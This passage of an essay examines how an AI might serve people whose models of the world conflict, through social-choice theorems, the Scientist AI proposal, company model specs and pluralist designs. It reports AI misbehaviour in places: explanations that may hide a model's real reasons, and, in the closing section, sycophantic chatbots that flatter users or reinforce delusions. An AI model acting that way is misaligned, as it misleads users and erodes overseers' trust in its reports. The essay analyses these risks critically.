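The researchers don't promise that the system would discover moral truths, if there are any. The system could supply the probabilities in the expected-value formula, but people would still have to supply the values.

An AI's answer can change facts that depend on acceptance. Suppose millions of people ask the same AI whether a bank will fail. If it gives a 90% chance, they will withdraw their money and the bank will probably fail. If it gives a 5% chance, they will leave their money in and the bank will probably survive. Either forecast would turn out to be about right, so the evidence can't determine which one the AI should give. Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to a separate program with explicit criteria that people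 can audit. Most people would presumably want the forecast that saves the bank, but someone has to write that preference about outcomes into the criteria.

### Who chooses the best model?

All these proposals rely on a model better than the public's, and someone has to decide which model that is. The biologist, the anglers and the farmers each think their own is best. Konya and colleagues rely on experts for now, but experts can disagree as much as the three psychiatrists did about replies on suicide.

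Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would consider many theories at once, rather than choosing a single model, and weight them by the evidence, starting with a preference for simple ones. Each extra bit it takes to write a theory down halves its starting probability, so a theory that needs ten more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. But if seven independent surveys each give results three times as likely under the more complicated theory, it becomes the more probable of the two.

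But the designer still has to choose the starting preferences and decide what counts as evidence. The 2026 design counts only things like measurements, proofs and the results of running a program as direct observations, and by default treats most other sources as statements somebody made. If the designer records the biologist's temperature readings as measurements, the AI will take them as true, but if the designer records them as the biologist's statements, the AI will also consider whether the biologist misread the thermometer or made the numbers up. A farmer who distrusts the official readings would insist on recording them as statements. So the designer is still deciding whose perceptions to trust when labelling the data. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for this labelling but don't yet have a finished procedure, and their safety argument doesn't cover data that someone has selected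 to mislead the system.

The best reply is that consensus has the same problem, since someone must choose whose models to merge and how to combine them. But evidence can expose a bad choice. If the AI relies on the biologist's model and the pools are still full of dead trout after it cuts irrigation, everyone on the river can see that something was wrong with the model. If it relies on a consensus, the dead trout show that the consensus was wrong, but it is still a consensus. Testing works best when the AI can make many forecasts with quick results, and works badly for decisions that people make only once or whose effects take decades to appear.

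### Can people check a model they don't understand?

An AI's model of reality might be better than any person's but impossible for people to follow. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes that the Scientist AI explain its answers through causes and effects, stated in words or mathematics, and that users be able to ask for more detail about any step. According to the paper, many individual answers would probably still be hard to interpret. A physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still judges a real stream by quick intuition that is hard to put into words, and the AI would do something similar.

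An AI might also give a convincing explanation that isn't its real reason. Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to assign a probability to every statement in an explanation, and that training penalises inconsistent probabilities. A false explanation would therefore tend to clash with the system's other answers. They concede that this doesn't fully solve the problem, because a network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

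Konya and colleagues offer a simpler safeguard, which is to turn predictions into written rules. Anyone on the river could check whether the AI had followed the rule "Keep the upper pool below 18°C in July", even if they couldn't understand the calculation behind it. The method loses some accuracy because it assumes that each rule has its effect independently of the others. People also need a way to find out when a rule is bad. Konya and colleagues suggest that superhuman AI could eventually replace the human experts who write the rules. People on the river would then understand what the AI was doing but be unable to judge whether it was wise.

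People already depend on bridges and medicines they couldn't design, because others test them and somebody is responsible when they fail. People could come to trust an AI's model for the same reasons. But different engineers design different bridges, while one AI model might manage hundreds of rivers, so a single mistake could kill fish in all of them. That is a good reason to keep running rival models, including ones most experts reject, and to compare their forecasts.

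An AI that follows the evidence also can't ignore what people believe, because their beliefs affect what they do. Suppose there is a one in four chance that the farmers, convinced that cormorants are to blame, will secretly go on pumping water at night. If they do, the chance of recovery falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The overall chance of recovery is then 0.7, and the expected value of cutting irrigation falls from 70 to 50. Even if the farmers are wrong about the cormorants, a model that left out their belief would overestimate the chance of recovery.

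### What companies and governments ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists the default behaviours from the first version, which include "Assume an objective point of view", "Express uncertainty" and "Don't try to change anyone's mind". These are hard to combine when a user has the facts wrong. If a user blames stress for ulcers, a model that describes the evidence objectively and well will change that user's mind.

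A later version of the Model Spec includes a principle headed "Seek the truth together", and users and developers can override most of the guidelines, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists both "Assume an objective point of view" and "Do not lie" at the user level of authority. Objectivity is therefore a default that a user can change, for example by asking for the strongest case against cormorants. This makes sense for someone preparing for a debate, but it would make less sense for an AI that controls a river, because one user's preferred version of the facts would affect everybody else.

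OpenAI also wants the public to have a say. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the goal as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". The mental health experiment suggests the public can help most with the objectives.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe AI behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom to turn good values and knowledge into good actions. The article *Anthropic is training Claude to disagree, and that may be its trump card* quotes a passage that asks the model to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". The Scientist AI is similarly free to depart from scientific consensus, but it is supposed to reach its conclusions by a defined calculation from recorded evidence, while Claude has to judge for itself what counts as a good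 reason.

In July 2025, a US executive order required the language models that federal agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. These requirements can conflict when the evidence favours one side of a political dispute. If the temperature readings support the biologist's explanation, a truth-seeking AI has to report that, and the farmers may well think it has taken sides. An AI that gave the anglers', the farmers' and the biologist's explanations equal space would look neutral but mislead everyone who relied on it. It is reasonable to ask an AI to be neutral about how much of the crop is worth giving up to protect the trout, but not about whether warm water kills young trout.

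## Can an AI serve people who keep different models?

The farmers may keep blaming cormorants whatever the temperature records show. The AI could judge what is good for each person by that person's own beliefs, without waiting for a model that everyone accepts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) worked out how such an AI would have to behave.

Critch and Russell require only that the AI's policy, its plan for what to do after any series of observations, be Pareto-optimal. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one person without being worse for someone else, as each of them judges it. Harsanyi, the economist who defended common priors, had shown that when people share the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a weighted sum of their values and never changes the weights. Critch and Russell prove that the weights have to change when beliefs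 differ.

### A bet on a cake

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake neither of them has seen. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0, and neither cares what colour it is. But Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it's green.

If the robot shares the cake, each gets 20. Suppose it instead gives Alice the whole cake if it's red and Bob the whole cake if it's green, which amounts to a bet between them on the color. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, so both prefer it to sharing.

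A robot with fixed weights can't carry out that bet. If Alice's interests have between a third and two thirds of the weight, the robot shares the cake whatever its colour. If they have more than two thirds, it gives her the whole cake even when the cake is green.

The theorem says that a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some starting weights w₁ and w₂, the robot always chooses the action *a* that maximises

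w₁ × P₁(*o*) × E₁(*a*) + w₂ × P₂(*o*) × E₂(*a*)

*o* is everything the robot has observed so far, and P₁(*o*) is the probability of those observations under Alice's model, given what the robot did. E₁(*a*) is how good action *a* will be for Alice, according to her model after she has updated it on *o*. The second half of the formula does the same for Bob, and each further person adds a term.

Suppose the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

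| What the robot does | Score with equal weights | Score after seeing a red cake |
|---|---|---|
| Gives Alice the whole cake | 15 | 27 |
| Shares the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Gives Bob the whole cake | 15 | 3 |

If Alice and Bob had each been only 60% sure, the ratio would have been 3 to 2, and the robot would still have shared.

The proof has two steps. First, because the robot can choose between policies at random, the pairs of results it can offer Alice and Bob form a shape with no dents. Every point on the shape's outer edge therefore maximises some weighted sum of what Alice expects for herself and what Bob expects for himself, and every Pareto-optimal policy lies on that edge. Second, the robot can treat the weights as the odds of an imaginary coin toss, where heads means that the world works as Alice thinks and the robot should serve her, and tails means the same for Bob. A red cake is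 evidence of heads, and the ordinary rules of probability move the odds from even to 9 to 1 in its favour.

The coin ties a question about how the world works to a question about whom to serve. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, Critch (2017) admits that many people would call this a mistake, but suggests it might explain why some people feel they can answer moral questions by observing the world.

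### Losing the bet

In the river example, everyone assigns the same values to the outcomes, so the formula amounts to a linear average of people's forecasts, with weights that change according to how well each person predicts. This average is a merged model, which the AI was meant to do without.

The changing weights are useful, though, because nobody has to agree in advance on how much of an expert the biologist is. If all fifty people start with equal weight and the AI acts immediately, it will stock the river. Suppose it surveys the pools first, and each survey has a result to which the biologist gave a probability of 0.9 and everyone else gave 0.3, but the surveys don't change anyone's own forecasts for the two plans. Each survey triples the biologist's weight relative to everyone else's, so the biologist counts for nine people after two surveys and 27 after three. After the third survey,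 cutting irrigation is worth 35.4 and stocking 27.5, so the AI cuts irrigation.

The rule is much less attractive when people want different things, because the weight then applies to their interests as well as their forecasts. A farmer who misjudges the temperature of the pools loses some say over what happens to the crops, even though the farmer wasn't wrong about how much the crops matter.

The losses can also become extreme. Suppose two people forecast an event that happens on 60% of days. One always gives it a probability of 0.6 and the other always 0.5. If they start with equal weight, the better forecaster outweighs the other by about 7.5 to 1 after 100 days and by about 560 million to 1 after 1,000. The other person could regain some weight by forecasting better later, but their old mistakes would still count. Anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens permanently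 loses all influence.

Critch argues that people who refuse such a deal turn down something each of them prefers at the time. His argument assumes they know each other's beliefs and have already decided not to change their own. He also lists problems the theorem leaves open. A policy that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too, so the starting weights have to come from somewhere else, such as bargaining. People might misreport their beliefs to gain influence, and someone with private information might want to trade it for a larger weight.

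Critch and Russell add that the people involved must still be willing to honour the deal after its bets are settled. That seems doubtful for a farmer who has lost nearly all influence over the water the farm depends on. The people who will live on the river in fifty years will not have agreed to any bet.

### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

The bet on the cake looks worse to an outsider than to Alice and Bob. Sharing gives them 40 points in total, while the bet gives them 30, whatever the colour. They both like the bet only because their expected scores add up to 54, which is more than the bet can give.

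Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses the term "spurious unanimity" for this kind of agreement, where people want the same action for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions considers building a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people dislike the traditional way of life and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and ideas to end it. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without changing much else, because they think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Both groups want the bridge, but they can't both be right about what it will do.

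*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives another example, in which two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and dying at −5, so each will fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six. Each puts it at 85% or more, so both choose to fight. At 85%, each man expects to gain 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, but the duel will leave them 4 points worse off in total, whoever wins.

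None of these writers concludes that the duel or the bridge must be wrong. Mongin argues that an outsider who decides for a group needs reasons, and that here the group's reasons oppose each other. The agreement therefore counts neither for nor against the bridge.

People could even choose an AI's rules in this way. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes voters who all support a two-thirds threshold for passing an amendment, because the amendment's supporters and opponents each believe they have more than two thirds of the votes. The anglers, the farmers and the biologist might likewise all vote for Critch and Russell's rule, because each expects to be the best forecaster.

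An AI therefore needs some way to tell which agreements to respect. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose that unanimity should count only if some single set of beliefs would make the action attractive to everybody. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above two thirds, and Bob only if it is below one third. The duel fails too, because the two men can't both have a five-in-six chance of winning. But if Alice likes pears and Bob likes apples, a swap passes, because it relies on their different tastes and not on anyone being wrong.

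This is a good test for an AI that acts for many people. It allows most ordinary trade and stops the AI from helping one person profit from another's mistake. However, it also forbids harmless bets, such as two friends betting $100 on the year Michael Jackson was born.

### Why beliefs and values resist separate merging

*The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proves that the obvious design for a consensus AI can't work if the AI must also respect people's unanimous preferences. That design would merge everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities, merge everyone's values into one set of scores, and use both to calculate expected value. The proof requires the group's beliefs to depend only on individual beliefs, and its values only on individual values. The group must also adopt any belief that all its members share, and must never choose an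 option when everyone prefers another available one (Pareto optimality). Only a dictatorial rule for beliefs, under which the group always adopts one particular person's beliefs, meets all these conditions.

The cake shows why. Suppose the robot has a merged probability *p* that the cake is red, and gives Alice's interests a share *v* of the weight. The bet is then worth

30 × [*p* × *v* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)]

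and sharing is worth 20. If the robot cares equally about Alice and Bob, the bet is worth 15 whatever it believes about the colour. If it thinks red and green are equally likely, the bet is worth 15 whomever it cares about. It will accept the bet that both of them want only if it leans towards one person in both its beliefs and its values.

How strongly the robot must favor one person depends on the alternative to the bet. Suppose the robot could also divide the cake in a way that Alice and Bob each value at 26. They would still prefer the bet, which each expects to be worth 27. Neither thinks the chance of red is above 0.9, so the robot's merged probability shouldn't be either. Even at 0.9, the robot will agree to the bet only if it gives Alice's interests at least about 96% of the weight. As the value of the alternative approaches 27, the robot has to come closer to adopting one person's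 beliefs and giving that person's interests all the weight.

Mongin published a similar theorem in 1995. An observer who follows the same standards of rational choice as everyone else and respects their unanimous preferences ends up copying one person's probabilities or one person's values. Under a stricter unanimity requirement, no such observer can exist.

Critch and Russell avoid this result by having their robot use each person's beliefs only to judge that person's interests, so it has no single view of the cake's colour.

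Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead ignore spurious unanimity. Under their weaker condition, an AI would have to respect an agreement only if everyone gives the same probabilities to the outcomes of the actions in question, as they would for a bet on a fair coin. They prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities and its values are a weighted sum of people's values. This is a strong argument for giving an AI a single merged model. In the duel, equal weights would give each man an even chance of winning and put the value of fighting at −2, so the AI wouldn't arrange it.

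Even agreement about probabilities can mislead if people have private information. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that the weaker requirement can commit a group to a choice that all its members would reject if they pooled what they knew. In an example from Mongin, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn in which one ball in ten is white, look at it and put it back. Both say there is a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who had drawn a black ball would have said 90%, so both must have drawn white. The total is therefore certainly even, and an AI that adopted their shared answer of 10% would be badly wrong.

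The difficulty remains even when people hold vaguer beliefs. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves an impossibility theorem for a much wider class of preferences and concludes that it is still difficult to respect unanimity without ignoring somebody. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that people can agree spuriously even when they consider the same range of probabilities plausible. In its example, two politicians both think the probability of an event lies between 0.2 and 0.8, but they can support a reform for incompatible reasons if each has a different part of that range in mind.

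### Translating between models

The theorems all concern an AI that chooses an action for the group. Takahashi wants AI to translate between world models, not merge them, and would leave the choice of action to people.

In his account, a translation succeeds if the listener can do something with it inside the listener's own model. It doesn't need to produce the same picture in both heads. He measures what goes missing with the formula

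loss = I(T; Y) − I(T′; Y)

where Y is what the speaker is trying to estimate, T is the speaker's own representation, T′ is the translated version, and I is the amount of information that one thing carries about another. Suppose a tagged trout is equally likely to be in any of four pools and an angler knows which. That knowledge is worth two bits. If the AI is translating for a farmer whose map of the river shows only an upper and a lower stretch, the farmer receives one bit and the loss is one bit. Takahashi would have the AI display that loss next to the translation, so that the farmer knows there is more to ask about.

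When a decision is due, the AI would set out several options and list which errors each would address, ignore, postpone, make impossible to notice, or make worse. Cutting irrigation would address the risk that the pools are too warm but ignore the risk that too few adult trout remain. Takahashi insists that detecting more errors than people do doesn't give an AI the right to decide which errors matter.

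This would better inform the meeting about the river, but the group must still choose. If it votes, the forty anglers win and the AI stocks the river, just as it would under a plain average. The AI also needs some model of the river to list the consequences of each option. It could run all three models and report three sets of consequences, which is honest but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Takahashi's discussion of prices suggests a more practical way to act without agreement. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he describes a price as a translation that loses nearly everything people know but still lets them coordinate. Suppose the farmers could sell their July water, and the biologist raised the money to buy it and leave it in the river. The farmers would think the biologist was wasting money, but they would be paid for their crops. The sale also passes the no-betting test, because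 both sides gain if the biologist is right. But it works only because someone can buy the water, and it gives the most influence to whoever has the most money.

### A patchwork of communities

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, want to give up the assumption that reasonable people would eventually agree. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and think much AI alignment research depends on it. They prefer the philosopher Richard Rorty's picture of moral progress as sewing together a huge, many-coloured quilt.

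Leibo and colleagues extend this to facts. Communities differ in what they count as good evidence, and may rely on experiments, scripture, elders or communal discussion, so Leibo and colleagues don't assume convergence on any kind of question. They point to research on traditional technologies, which people often use successfully without understanding why they work.

Leibo and colleagues propose that AI systems should know much more about the situation they are in, that communities should be able to shape the systems they use, that the systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and that many overlapping authorities should share control. A company could still train one general model with basic safeguards, which others would adapt. An assistant for comedy writers could risk an offensive joke that would be unacceptable from a technical support assistant. They argue that a single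 system for every setting has to be bland enough for the strictest one.

This works well for jokes and manners. It would also let the anglers and the farmers each have an assistant that talks about the river in familiar terms. But there is only one sluice gate, so the anglers' assistant can't open it while the farmers' assistant keeps it shut.

Leibo and colleagues rely on courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise to handle such conflicts. People can accept a judge's ruling they think is wrong because they respect the process. This is a realistic account of how societies survive disagreement, but a court that hears a dispute about irrigation still has to decide whether low water is killing the trout. It listens to witnesses, applies rules of evidence and makes a finding, which then serves as the working model for everyone bound by the judgment, whether or not they believe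 it. A patchwork society therefore still produces shared models of fact, one dispute at a time, and the procedure makes them acceptable.

The claim that standards of evidence are local is also weaker for facts about rivers than for manners. If the biologist is right, warm water would kill young trout even if every community on the river distrusted thermometers. Leibo and colleagues partly allow for this, since they separate disagreements that better information might resolve from those that come from incompatible worldviews. The trout dispute seems to be mostly of the first kind, even if it has also come to involve who trusts the water agency.

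### A world for each person

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Personal Universes*, proposes to avoid merging by giving each person a separate simulated universe, realistic enough to pass for the real one, which an AI continually adjusts to suit that person. He assumes that an AI could learn each person's values accurately, and argues that combining them is the hardest part of alignment. The other inhabitants of a universe could be characters with no conscious experience. Two people could share a universe if they accepted a common set of values, with the option of a "divorce".

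If the idea were applied to models of fact, each person's model would be true of the world that person lived in, so there would be no need to merge the models. Cormorants could really be what kills the trout in the farmers' universes, while warm water could be the cause in the biologist's.

But the computers would still be in the original world and would need electricity, cooling and repairs. Yampolskiy lists protecting that world and dividing its resources among the simulations as unsolved problems. If the computers drew their cooling water from the river, some AI would need an accurate model of the river, and a mistake in that model could affect everyone at once.

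Yampolskiy claims the arrangement is better for everybody except those who want other people's lives to go worse. He overlooks people who care about something outside their own experience. The biologist may want actual trout to survive, and would gain nothing from a convincing imitation. Yampolskiy suggests that people should probably forget they are in a simulation, to protect them from feeling that nothing around them is real. The biologist would then have a false belief about what he or she cared about most.

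### When an AI agrees too readily

Chatbots can already adapt too closely to one person's view of the world. Researchers call an AI sycophantic if it tells people what they want to hear instead of what the evidence supports. Training can encourage this, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. The company later said training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

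Sycophancy does more harm when someone treats the AI's agreement as independent evidence. Suppose a man is 60% sure that his neighbours are tampering with his water pump, and he asks a chatbot that would agree with him whatever the truth was. Its agreement is not evidence that he is right, so he should stay at 60%. But if he thinks the chatbot is twice as likely to agree when he is right as when he is wrong, he will be 98% sure after five conversations.

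Such a loop could be dangerous for someone who is losing touch with reality. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 560,000 people. A small change in how readily a model agrees with its users could therefore reach hundreds of thousands of vulnerable people. The figure doesn't show that the chatbot caused or worsened their condition, and many would have been ill anyway.

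The experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues showed that an AI can strengthen people's belief in a conspiracy theory by arguing for it. The researchers told the AI to persuade people and didn't select participants for mental illness, so the results don't measure how ordinary sycophancy affects people with delusions. But they make it likely that an AI's agreement has some effect.

An AI can use someone's model to understand them without endorsing it. Suppose a woman believes that the town has poisoned her tap water, and she has stopped drinking. A good doctor or friend would not tell her she is right, as a sycophantic AI would. Nor would they treat her as an AI following Critch and Russell's rule would, judging her interests by her own beliefs and then giving those interests less weight each time a test of the water came back clean.

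A better AI would use her beliefs to predict what she will do, and still give her interests full weight. It might arrange for bottled water today, because she'll drink it, and offer to help her get a laboratory she trusts to test the tap water. It would also encourage her to see a doctor. But if the town really had contaminated the supply, the AI should also warn the neighbours, so it needs its own estimate of whether the water is safe.
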